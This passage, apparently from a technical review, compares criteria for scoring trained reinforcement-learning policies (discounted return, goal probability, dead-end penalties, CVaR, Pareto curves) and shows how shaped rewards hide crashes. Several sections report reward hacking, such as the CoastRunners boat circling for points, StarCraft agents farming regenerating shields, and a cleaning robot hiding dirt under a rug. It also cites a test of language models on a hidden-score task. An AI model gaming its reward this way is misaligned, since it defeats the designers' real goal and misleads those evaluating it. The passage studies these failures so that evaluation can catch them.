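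Their translation does not preserve the rest of the ranking, however. A policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the formula, but it can be much lower. Suppose the task is to keep visiting a certain state, and the agent can either alternate between its home and that state or rest at home. In the simpler version of the construction, for environments whose possible transitions are known, the machine selects one way of satisfying the formula, here constant alternation, and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An agent that rests for one step and then alternates forever satisfies the formula with certainty but has an average reward of 0, the same as an agent that never visits the state. This does no harm in training, since a policy with the full reward exists, but average reward would be a misleading score for comparing trained policies.

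*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) had earlier reduced such properties to ordinary goal probability. An automaton follows the run and marks certain transitions as accepting. The run satisfies the property if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. Hahn and colleagues add an artificial goal to the model. At each accepting transition, the run moves to this goal with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is just below 1. A run that keeps taking accepting transitions is certain to reach the goal eventually, while one that takes only a few will probably miss it.

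The probability of reaching the artificial goal is at least the probability of satisfying the property, and exceeds it by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final pattern. Hahn and colleagues used this bound to prove that, for every ζ above some threshold, a policy that maximises the first probability also maximises the second. The bound also gives a partial guarantee about rankings. If one policy's probability of satisfying the property exceeds another's by more than (1 − ζ)f, with f taken from the worse policy, then the better policy also has the higher probability of reaching the artificial goal.

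Because the artificial goal gives a reward only at the end, rewards arrive very late and training needs long episodes. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) develops a version with earlier rewards, which is equivalent to a form of discounting. *DeepLTL* (2024) uses a related remedy, eventual discounting, which it takes from Voloshin and colleagues. Eventual discounting applies the discount only when the run visits an accepting state, so the time taken to get there doesn't reduce the return. *DeepLTL* shows why this matters with a choice between an action that always leads to success and one that fails with probability 0.01. Ordinary discounting can give the riskier action the higher return, and eventual discounting reverses that ranking.

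### How close to 1 the discount factor has to be

Practitioners can reply that these impossibility results hardly matter, because a discount factor close enough to 1 gives the right answer. In a known, finite MDP this is often true. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. A success after T steps then counts γᵀ instead of 1, and the loss, 1 − γᵀ, is at most (1 − γ)T. Averaging over all episodes gives

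p − (1 − γ)m ≤ J ≤ p

where p is the goal probability and m is the mean of T, with failed episodes counted as 0. If one policy's goal probability exceeds another's by δ, their expected returns are in the same order whenever (1 − γ)m is less than δ, where m belongs to the better policy.

A finite MDP has finitely many policies that pick a fixed action in each state. Their goal probabilities therefore have a smallest nonzero difference δ, and m has a largest value, so some γ below 1 correctly orders every pair with unequal goal probabilities. Discounting can still break ties between policies with equal goal probabilities. If randomised policies are included, no single γ below 1 orders every unequal pair correctly, because q can be arbitrarily small.

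Both δ and m depend on the transition probabilities, which the training algorithm usually does not know. The threshold for ζ has the same form, (1 − ζ)f < δ, where f is now the largest value for any policy. Alur and colleagues describe other translations whose discount factor must also exceed a bound that depends on the transition probabilities. In *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024), the reward has two discount factors, and its value equals the probability of satisfying the formula only in the limit as both go to 1.

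Partial knowledge of the environment can be enough to choose a suitable discount factor. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives an explicit discount factor at which maximising the discounted return maximises the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. Computing it in general requires the number of states and the smallest nonzero transition probability. But any bound based on only these two numbers has to hold even in environments where reaching the goal takes a very long time. If an agent must succeed ten times in a row to reach the goal, succeeds with probability 0.1 each time, and starts again after every failure, there are only ten states before the goal, but the expected time to reach it is about 11 billion steps. To guarantee the right order for a difference in goal probability of 0.1, the inequality above then requires γ to be within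 about 10⁻¹¹ of 1.

Numerical learning can require a ζ closer to 1 than the theory does. Hahn and colleagues tested a model in which one path passes through many accepting transitions but ends in failure, while the other passes through none on the way but ends in certain success. Every ζ identifies the right path in theory, but after 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each, the learner rated the two paths equally at low values of ζ and chose between them at random, so it succeeded with probability 0.5. At higher values it chose the right path, though its estimate for the failing path reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

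### What the unknown probabilities cost

An algorithm could also raise the discount factor as it learns. Le and colleagues run a standard discounted algorithm repeatedly, with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and with growing accuracy. They proved that the standard algorithm almost surely fails in only finitely many rounds, and that from some round onwards, every round in which it succeeds gives a policy that is optimal for the average reward. Combined with their translation, this means an algorithm can learn any ω-regular objective in the limit, although an observer can't tell from which round onwards the policies are optimal.

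Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no method can remove this uncertainty. They studied guarantees that an algorithm will, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that does not depend on the transition probabilities. Such a guarantee exists only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, which excludes "eventually reach the goal" and "never crash". Alur and colleagues independently proved that the guarantee is impossible for safety properties.

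The proof uses two environments that look the same most of the time. In one, the first action leads to the goal with a small probability ρ in each step and the second action leads to a trap with probability ρ. In the other, the roles are reversed. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. Until it has seen one of these rare moves, the agent can only guess which environment it is in. To be right with probability 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted chance of failure, it needs at least

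N ≥ log(2δ) ÷ log(1 − ρ)

samples. For δ = 0.1 this is about 1,600 samples if ρ is 0.001 and 1.6 million if ρ is one in a million. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this example with ρ between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as ρ fell.

These theorems are about finding a good policy, which is harder than scoring a given one. But an evaluator who can only run a simulator has a similar difficulty with the waiting agent, because an agent with a tiny q looks just like one that never goes. A step limit removes the difficulty in both tasks. Yang and colleagues' theorem allows the formula "Reach the goal within 1,000 steps", and the probability of satisfying it changes continuously with q. The policy that goes at once satisfies it in every episode, the policy with q = 0.0001 in 9.5% of episodes, and the policy that always waits in none. An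 undiscounted goal reward of 1 reproduces this ranking, as it does with any step limit.

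## Criteria that combine goal probability, cost and risk

Researchers in automated planning, who compute policies from a known model instead of training them, faced the same conflict. Their standard task, the stochastic shortest path problem, is to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost, without discounting. Each action has a cost, such as time or fuel, and costs stop accumulating when the agent reaches the goal. The textbook version assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, and that an agent that never reaches it accumulates cost without limit. A policy that might never reach the goal then has infinite expected cost, as in Koenig and Liu's staircase example.

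This assumption excludes dead ends, the states from which the goal is out of reach. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) examines what happens without it. If the agent can avoid every dead end from its starting state, expected cost still works. But if every policy carries some risk of a dead end, every policy has infinite expected cost. A policy with a 5% chance of reaching a dead end then scores the same as one with a 15% chance, so expected cost cannot rank the policies. The paper proposes two replacements.

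### A price for failure

One replacement assigns a finite penalty D to ending up in a dead end. In one example, someone has an expensive concert ticket and remembers only on the day of the concert that it is in another city. A business jet is very expensive and almost guarantees arriving on time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the passenger may well miss the connection. Missing the concert would lose them no more than the price of the ticket, so the airline is the rational choice.

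Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the jet costs 3,000 and arrives on time with probability 0.99, the airline costs 150 and arrives on time with probability 0.7, and the concert ticket is worth 200. The expected cost is 3,000 + 0.01 × 200 = 3,002 for the jet and 150 + 0.3 × 200 = 210 for the airline. The jet is the better choice only if the ticket is worth more than about 9,800.

Charging D has an odd side effect. Suppose a state has a single action, which costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from that state is

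ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

For D = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 1.01 + 99 = 100.01. The state therefore costs more than a dead end, even though the agent could still succeed from that state. Kolobov and colleagues point out that raising D doesn't help, but this is because the action's cost in their example rises with D. If the action always cost 1.01, any D above 101 would remove the anomaly, although for every D the anomaly occurs in some model.

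Their solution lets the agent give up in any state at a cost of D, so the optimal expected cost from any state is at most D. Giving up works like an extra action that leads straight to the goal, which turns the task back into an ordinary shortest path problem that standard algorithms can solve. However, some runs that reach the goal in this modified model are ones where the agent gave up, and these should not count as successes when computing goal probabilities.

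### Probability first, cost second

For some failures, no finite cost seems right. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every route carries a risk of death and climbers may consider the cost of dying infinite. For such problems, Kolobov and colleagues rank policies by goal probability and compare costs only between policies with equal goal probabilities. They average cost over successful episodes only, because failed ones would make the average infinite.

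That average would be a poor criterion by itself. A policy that succeeds in only 1% of episodes, but takes 10 steps when it does, would rank above one that always succeeds in 11 steps. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) describes optimising this average alone as the conditional stochastic shortest path problem, which is separate from the classical stochastic shortest path problem.

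Kolobov and colleagues prove that, in any given model, once the dead-end penalty D exceeds some threshold, the policies with the lowest expected cost are the ones that the probability-first rule selects. They illustrate the threshold with a choice between two actions. The first costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. The second costs 3 and always reaches the goal. At D = 4 the first action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the two actions tie, even though the first fails half the time. At any higher D, the second action has the lower expected cost.

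The threshold in this example is the extra cost divided by the gain in goal probability, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. If the gain were 0.001, the threshold would be 2,000. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D but found it easy to guess. On 21 benchmark problems, setting D to 500 produced policies that were optimal by both criteria, and computing them was at least ten times faster than applying the probability-first rule directly.

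A probability-first rule ranks policies lexicographically, and in general no single reward can reproduce such a ranking. The theorem is compatible with this because it covers only the best policies in one model. Freire and Delgado (2017) proved in *GUBS* that for any fixed D there is a model in which the policy with the higher goal probability also has the higher expected cost.

Even for the best policies, the criteria can disagree when failure is unavoidable. Suppose policies A and B both reach the goal in 90% of episodes, and no policy does better. Under A, 80% of episodes succeed at a cost of 1, and the other 20% cost 100 and end in a last attempt that succeeds half the time. Under B, every episode costs 15. Successful episodes cost 12 on average under A and 15 under B, so the probability-first rule selects A. Over all episodes, however, A costs 20.8 on average and B costs 15. Both also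 incur D in 10% of episodes, so raising D never makes A's expected cost lower than B's. Freire and Delgado's narrower version of the theorem therefore guarantees agreement on costs only for policies that always reach the goal.

Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, use a variant called minimum cost given maximum probability. It also puts goal probability first, but it includes the cost of failed episodes up to the dead end. This variant selects B. It suits tasks in which a failed attempt still uses fuel or money.

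### Trading a little probability for a lot of cost

Both probability-first rules allow any increase in cost for any gain in goal probability. Freire and Delgado object to this with the example of a person who wants to cross a river upstream of a waterfall. The person can walk 10,000 metres to a bridge, or swim across, which is less dangerous the farther upstream they walk first. Under a probability-first rule, the person always walks to the bridge. Such a rule also ranks a policy with a goal probability of 0.90 and a cost of 1,000 above one with 0.89 and a cost of 1.

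One criterion gives each episode a score of u(C), where C is its total cost, plus a bonus K if it reaches the goal. The function u falls as the cost rises but stays within fixed limits. If K is larger than the distance between those limits, every successful episode scores higher than every failed one. Policies are ranked by their average score, which still allows trade-offs between goal probability and cost.

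In their experiments, Freire and Delgado used u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which lies between 0 and 1. If failed episodes have infinite cost, u is 0 for them. With K = 10, the higher-cost policy scores 0.90 × 10 = 9.0 and the lower-cost one scores 0.89 × (10 + 0.905) ≈ 9.7. The higher-cost policy scores higher when K exceeds about 80.5. When K exceeds 89, a policy with a goal probability of 0.90 scores higher than one with 0.89, whatever their costs.

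According to *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, one drawback for planners is that the best action depends on the cost the agent has already accumulated, so an optimal policy needs memory. An evaluator who scores finished episodes avoids this problem because each episode's total cost is already known.

### Limits on failure and on delay

A planner who assigns a penalty to failure does not know in advance what failure rate will result. Otsubo (2024) raises this problem in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* and also considers probability-first policies too conservative. He instead minimises cost among all policies whose failure probability is at most a chosen ε.

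In the earlier calculation, the fast car crashes in 15% of episodes and the careful car in 5%, and their episodes last 18.5 and 78 steps on average. If ε = 0.10, only the careful car of the two meets the limit. A policy that chooses fast or careful driving with equal probability before each trip also meets it, crashing in exactly 10% of episodes and taking 48.25 steps on average. Otsubo's optimal policies are mixtures of this kind. The limit holds for the average trip, but a passenger on a fast trip still faces a 15% risk.

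*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) maximises expected return subject to a minimum probability that the whole episode stays safe, and requires a stated confidence that the policy meets this constraint. The constraint limits the probability of any violation, whereas safety benchmarks commonly limit average cost. During training, the algorithm subtracts a weighted safety cost from the return and adjusts the weight as the confidence changes. This helps it find a policy, although a single reward generally cannot reproduce how a threshold ranks all policies.

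The percentile criterion asks for a policy whose total cost stays within a bound ℓ with probability at least α. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) illustrates it with an employee's journey to work. Driving has the lowest expected time, 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic, which occurs 10% of the time. The train takes 37 minutes with probability 0.9, and an employee who is willing to wait through one delay has a 99% chance of arriving within 40 minutes. An employee who must arrive within 40 minutes on 95% of days should therefore take the train.

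If every step has cost 1, the percentile criterion is a limit on the step-bounded goal probability. Dead ends cause no difficulty, because an episode with infinite cost counts as exceeding the bound. A model checker can compute the probability by including the cost so far in each state, but this makes the model grow with ℓ.

Randour and colleagues also combine criteria. If the employee must never take longer than 60 minutes, driving and waiting indefinitely for a train are both unacceptable. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. A better plan is to try the train and go home for the bicycle after three delays in a row. This plan takes at most 58 minutes and averages 37.3. Another example requires a journey of at most 40 minutes in 80% of cases and a price of at most $10 in 50%. Taking a taxi fails the price requirement and relying on the bus fails the time requirement, but trying the bus once and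 then taking a taxi satisfies both.

### Pareto curves

Someone who cannot choose weights or limits for the criteria beforehand can ask for all the Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one criterion without doing worse on another, and the results of all such policies form the Pareto curve. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm that approximates this curve for several probabilities at once, in time polynomial in the size of the model.

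Suppose a third car reaches the goal in 88% of episodes and takes 60 steps on average. It is more reliable than the fast car (85%, 18.5 steps) and quicker than the careful one (95%, 78 steps), so neither beats it in both respects. But using the careful car on 30% of trips and the fast car on the rest also reaches the goal 88% of the time, in about 36 steps on average. The third car is therefore not Pareto-optimal if such mixtures are allowed.

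*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) estimates the curve by simulating many randomly chosen policies. With the stated confidence, the trade-offs it reports are achievable, but a finite number of samples can't rule out a better policy. This matters less to an evaluator who only has to compare a fixed list of trained policies. The evaluator can discard any policy that another on the list beats, but still has to choose among the rest.

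### Quantiles and tail averages

An average describes what happens over many repetitions. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) argues that it gives little insight into a system that runs only once, such as a Mars rover's mission or a retirement savings plan. Tail measures describe the bad outcomes. The value-at-risk at level t is a quantile, the smallest cost that the outcome exceeds with probability at most t. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction t of outcomes.

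In Meggendorfer's example, the cost is 2 with probability 0.20, 5 with probability 0.35, 7 with probability 0.25, 8 with probability 0.05 and 9 with probability 0.15. The mean is 5.65. At t = 0.4 the value-at-risk is 7. The worst 40% of outcomes consist of all the 9s, all the 8s and enough of the 7s to make up the remaining 20%, so

CVaR = (0.15 × 9 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.20 × 7) ÷ 0.4 = 7.875

If the highest cost were 900 instead of 9, the value-at-risk would still be 7, but the CVaR would rise to 342. Meggendorfer therefore warns against minimising a quantile alone, because the costs beyond it can be arbitrarily high. CVaR equals the mean at t = 1 and approaches the worst case as t approaches 0.

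The same definitions apply to returns, where low values are the bad ones. With the usual Racetrack rewards and γ = 0.99, the earlier example policies score as follows:

| | Fast | Careful | Circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 62.7 | 40.8 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −45.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −45.2 | −33.4 | 0 |

At the 10% level, CVaR ranks the careful policy first, which corrects the order that discounting had reversed. At the 5% level, the circling policy comes first. The worst 5% of episodes are all crashes for both the careful and the fast policy, so CVaR no longer reflects that the fast policy crashes three times as often. The careful policy scores higher than the fast one only because its crashes come later. At any level below the failure rate, CVaR depends on how bad failures are but not on how common they are.

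Unlike the mean, the CVaR of a mixture of policies need not equal the average of their separate CVaRs. Choosing between the fast and careful policies by coin toss gives a CVaR of −42.3 at the 10% level, far below the average of their separate CVaRs, −19.8. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, give this as one reason why methods for means do not carry over directly to CVaR. They study requirements that combine a minimum mean with a minimum CVaR and a minimum quantile.

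Unavoidable dead ends are a problem for CVaR too. If a failed episode has infinite cost, any chance of failure makes the tail average infinite, so the user again has to assign a finite cost to failure. A quantile stays finite as long as the failure probability is at most t.

### What a probability leaves out

Expected return is the right measure if each episode's return equals what that episode is worth. Expected utility theory, on which Freire and Delgado build, supports this, because it shows that a person whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions ranks gambles by the average of some utility. The argument also covers people who are averse to risk, since utility can fall faster than the money lost. For them, the right score may be a function of the episode's total cost, as in Freire and Delgado's u(C), instead of a plain sum of step rewards.

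Goal probability counts each episode only as a success or a failure, so it can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose a delivery is worth 10, and one robot delivers 97% of its parcels while another delivers 96%. When the first robot fails, it does damage worth 10,000. When the second fails, the parcel comes back and costs 5 to resend. The first robot's expected value per parcel is 9.7 − 300 = −290.3 and the second's is 9.6 − 0.2 = 9.4, yet goal probability ranks the first robot higher. Reporting a separate violation probability would help only if someone had labelled the damage as unsafe.

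Unbounded goal probability also treats reaching the goal in 20 steps the same as reaching it in 2,000, and a failed episode that came within one cell of the goal the same as any other failure. Rewards can reflect both speed and closeness to the goal. Belzner and Wirsing count each episode as either safe or unsafe, but note that their safety cost could instead vary with the severity of each violation.

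The result can also depend on the threshold the designer sets between safe and unsafe. Suppose one car passes 0.4 metres from a pedestrian in 10% of its episodes, another passes 0.6 metres from one in 30%, and both keep well away in the rest. If "unsafe" means closer than 0.5 metres, the first car's violation probability is 10% and the second's is 0%, so the second is safer by this measure. If it means closer than 0.7 metres, the probabilities are 10% and 30%, and the first is safer.

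Expected return and probabilities share some weaknesses because both come from the same model. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, describe a drone that can fly close past some trees or keep its distance. Both routes may reach the target with certainty in the model, but a single gust that overrides one of the drone's moves can make the close route fail. Grover and colleagues therefore count how many such disturbances it takes to push a policy's success probability below a required level.

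Expected return is a good criterion only if the rewards are right, and the Racetrack rewards were chosen because they trained well. Reporting probabilities lets the evaluator decide later how much each outcome is worth. Given the goal probability p and the violation probability q, anyone can compute Gp − Cq with their own value G for reaching the goal and penalty C for a violation, provided that only the outcome matters and not the delay. The probabilities can't be recovered from the expected return alone. With the usual Racetrack rewards and no discounting, an expected return of 92.5 could come from a policy that crashes in 5% of episodes or from one that never crashes and times out in 7.5%.

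## How shaped rewards conceal failures

An undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else makes expected return equal to goal probability. Few people train with it, because an untrained policy acts almost at random, and until it reaches the goal by luck, every episode returns 0 and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023), which proposes measuring goal probability at intervals during training, calls this reward too sparse for large state spaces.

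In one of the 2022 Racetrack experiments by Gros and colleagues, a car that began every episode on the start line needed about 17,000 episodes to reach the goal for the first time. A car placed on random cells sometimes began close to the goal, and it first got there soon after training started. Harder tasks may never produce a first success. In the computer game NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, explains that agents succeed too rarely for success to be the only reward. Researchers commonly train on the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

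The Racetrack crash penalty of 20 to 50 was also chosen because policies trained well with it. The threshold for scoring above a parked car would explain why cars stood still under harsher penalties, but not why they crashed quickly under milder ones, because a car that always crashes scores below a parked one at any penalty. Those policies either risked crashing to finish early or had not finished learning. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that such tuning is separate from the qualities that matter in the application.

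### Bonuses that cancel out

Reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate progress, is the usual remedy for sparse rewards. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus is harmless. The designer chooses a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

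F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, … , s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes. If Φ is 0 in all states that end an episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If an episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to 0, provided Φ is bounded. Either way, the shaped expected return is

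J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

After the sum telescopes, the subtracted term depends on where episodes start and not on the policy, so it shifts every policy's score by the same amount and preserves the whole ranking. People usually cite the theorem for a weaker guarantee, that the best policies stay the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates that guarantee for potentials that do not change over time.

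Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies by expected return, including that ranking's faults. In the earlier example, the fast car scores 62.7 and the careful one 40.8, although the fast car crashes three times as often. Shaping with any potential leaves the difference at exactly 21.9 points.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and its reward depended on how many cells a sensor read as clean. Osei added potential-based bonuses for approaching the dirt and the bin. The trained robot reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24 but delivered no dirt. Another robot, trained with demonstrations and with penalties for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, also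 scored 23 but delivered two of the four pieces. Each result comes from one trained robot on one layout. Osei also ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that only covered dirt scored 24.0 on average, and the one that delivered it scored 23.9.

### Bonuses that do not cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any bonus that is not potential-based changes which policy is best in some environment. Such bonuses typically fail by rewarding loops. If a designer gives a car 1 point for every cell of progress towards the goal and subtracts nothing for moving away, the car can drive back and forth and collect points indefinitely. With a potential-based bonus and no discounting, the bonuses along any route that returns to the same state add up to 0.

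The best-known loop is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish first but earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that the points would reflect finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. Google DeepMind (2020) described the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. Counting how often the boat finished would have revealed the problem.

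Dharna and colleagues describe the same mechanism in simulated StarCraft II battles. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units and their shields. Some of these units regenerate their shields, and the trained policies let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of eliminating the units.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models on a small grid version of the boat race, showing them one reward while keeping a hidden score for safe behaviour. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 out of about 50 on the visible reward and 12.7 out of about 45 on the hidden score. Low scores on both look more like incompetence than exploitation. The researchers only prompted the models and did not train them on the task, so the models had no chance to discover a loop by trial and error.

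### Unfinished sums and the wrong score

Even a bonus of the right form can mislead if the final term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. Take the usual Racetrack rewards with γ = 0.99, and suppose the potential rises from 0 at the start to 90 just before the goal. A car that crashes there in step 20 loses 41.3 points for the crash but keeps 73.6 points in bonuses, so its shaped return is 32.3, higher than the 0 for a car that never moves. Setting the potential to 0 in crashed states corrects this, because the crash then cancels the bonuses the car had collected.

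Timeouts are harder to correct because an episode can run out of time in any ordinary state. A car that drives to the same place and waits there until a 100-step limit keeps 32.9 points. Training algorithms can correct this by adding an estimate of future rewards after a truncation, but an evaluator who only sums the rewards received leaves that estimate out.

The bonuses also fail to cancel if the evaluator sums them without the discount factor. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal and a car parks 50 cells away. Its bonus at each step is 0.99 × (−50) + 50 = 0.5. With discounting, these bonuses add up to at most 50, the same constant that every policy receives from that start, but without it they add up to 500 over 1,000 steps. A car that drives steadily to the goal in 20 steps gets only about 155 without discounting, including the 100 for arriving.

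Evaluators can avoid all of these errors by leaving the bonuses out of the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward. Knox and colleagues advise researchers to define the true reward and the shaping reward separately and to report both returns.

### Driving rewards and the crash rates they allow

Knox and colleagues surveyed published work on autonomous driving and found that it rarely followed that advice. They were confident that 13 of 19 papers used shaped rewards, for example for staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. Such rewards can make driving less safe, since a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian. They studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none identified which part of its reward was shaping or discussed whether the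 shaping preserved the best policies. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy was satisfactory.

Rewards for distance covered are a particular problem, because a car keeps them when it crashes. In the reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, the car earns 1 point per metre of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful one-kilometre trip earns 1,003 points and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 501. Only about 2 points of the difference come from the crash penalty, and the rest come from the distance not driven. A car that crashes halfway on every trip therefore has nearly the same mean return (501) as one that completes half its trips and stays parked the rest of the time (501.5).

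Of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could check, only two gave staying parked a higher return than crashing halfway. These two have the following break-even points between driving and parking:

| | Driving through a crowd | Turning at an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Return, successful trip | −31.4 | 0.8 |
| Return, parked | −120 | −1 |
| Return, crash halfway | −2,342 | −10.1 |
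| Break-even success probability | 96.2% | 83.5% |
| Successful trips per crash | 25 | 5 |
| Distance driven per crash | 1.02 km | 0.11 km |

The value −2,342 follows from the stated reward formula. The paper's appendix lists −515.71, which leaves out the effect of speed, but its break-even probability matches the full formula.

Under the stricter of the two, driving still earns a higher return than parking for a car that, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, crashes about 2,000 times as often per kilometre as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the simulated trips are only 20 to 40 metres long and consist mostly of hazards, whereas human drivers also cover long stretches of empty road. But such a car crashes once for every 25 successful trips, which would be unacceptable on any road.

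A designer can defend a low crash penalty as a way to keep the car from learning to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest treating the low penalty as temporary shaping and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The evaluator then scores the finished policy with the true value.

### Rare failures in a mean

Even without shaping, a rare crash hardly changes the average return. With the usual Racetrack rewards and no discounting, a crash returns 150 points less than a success. If one episode in 1,000 ends in a crash, the mean falls from 100 to 99.85, and an evaluator needs a great many episodes to detect a change that small.

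A tiny gain in speed can offset the loss. Suppose one policy always reaches the goal in step 21. Another takes one step less, but in one episode out of 150 it crashes in step 20 instead of arriving. At γ = 0.99 the two have the same expected return:

0.99¹⁹ × (100 − 150 ÷ 150) = 0.99¹⁹ × 99 = 0.99²⁰ × 100 ≈ 81.8

The same exchange rate applies at any trip length. Therefore, a team that sees its mean return rise by half a point can't tell whether the car has become safer or has become faster and more dangerous.

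Averaging over starting positions has a similar effect. If a car crashes whenever it starts in a particular 1% of the cells and succeeds everywhere else, its mean undiscounted return is 98.5. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* maps a trained Racetrack policy's expected return and goal probability from each cell, and both vary widely. The paper compares such weak regions to a child running in front of a car, which is rare in training but critical.

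In *PyDSMC*, Gros and colleagues measured several properties of each of eight trained agents, so mean returns can be compared with the individual outcomes behind them. One agent controls Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot that earns points for speed and loses them for using too much force. Its mean undiscounted return is 3,247, with a standard deviation of 1,146, but 0.9% of its episodes end with a negative return. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put only about 0.2% of episodes below zero, so even a reader who knows both numbers would underestimate the failures.

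### Different agents with the same score

Two of the other agents are the MiniGrid agent described earlier, which avoids the moving obstacles but often runs out of time, and one that drives in traffic. The MiniGrid agent earns up to 1 for a success, depending on its speed, −1 for a collision and 0 for a timeout. Gros and colleagues report these averages:

| Property | MiniGrid | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
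| Return, γ = 0.99 | 0.14 | 170.49 |
| Return, undiscounted | 0.25 | 208.79 |
| Episode length | 112.2 | 31.69 |
| Goal probability | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Collision or crash probability | 0.0 | 0.08 |

Since the MiniGrid agent has practically no collisions, its successful episodes must earn 0.25 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.51 on average, which corresponds to about 78 steps. Suppose another agent is equally fast when it succeeds but never times out, so that every failure is a collision. If g is its goal probability, it has the same undiscounted return when

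0.51g − (1 − g) = 0.25

This gives g ≈ 0.83. An agent that reaches the goal in 83% of episodes and collides in 17% would therefore have the same score as one that reaches it in 49% and never collides. An agent that needs only 20 steps to reach the goal could collide in a third of its episodes and still score 0.25.

The team measured an average episode length of about 112 steps, which would be expected if the 51% of episodes without a success all ran to the 144-step limit. The agent could have produced these numbers by standing still or by wandering around until time ran out, and one would have to look at the episodes themselves to tell which it did.

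The traffic agent drives in ProcGrid Traffic Gym, an extension of Racetrack with randomly generated tracks. It earns 150 for reaching the goal, loses 100 for a crash, and collects up to 100 more for passing subgoals. The paper gives the highest possible undiscounted return as 150, which cannot be right if the mean is 208.79. With the subgoals included, the maximum is 250. Successes then contribute 0.84 × 250 = 210 to the mean and crashes subtract 8, and the remaining 7 points or so would come from subgoals collected in failed episodes. Readers who compare the mean with 150 will misjudge the score, which is 84% of the actual maximum. The error may also affect the error margin, because the team's statistical method for this return relies on a known range, and its guarantee would not hold if they entered the stated one.

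Here too, a different agent could have the same mean. If the 8% in the table are the only crashes, these figures imply that failed episodes collect about 42 subgoal points each. An agent that never crashes but times out in 20% of episodes would then also score about 209. Whether that agent is better depends on how much worse a crash is than a timeout.

### When a model gives the reward

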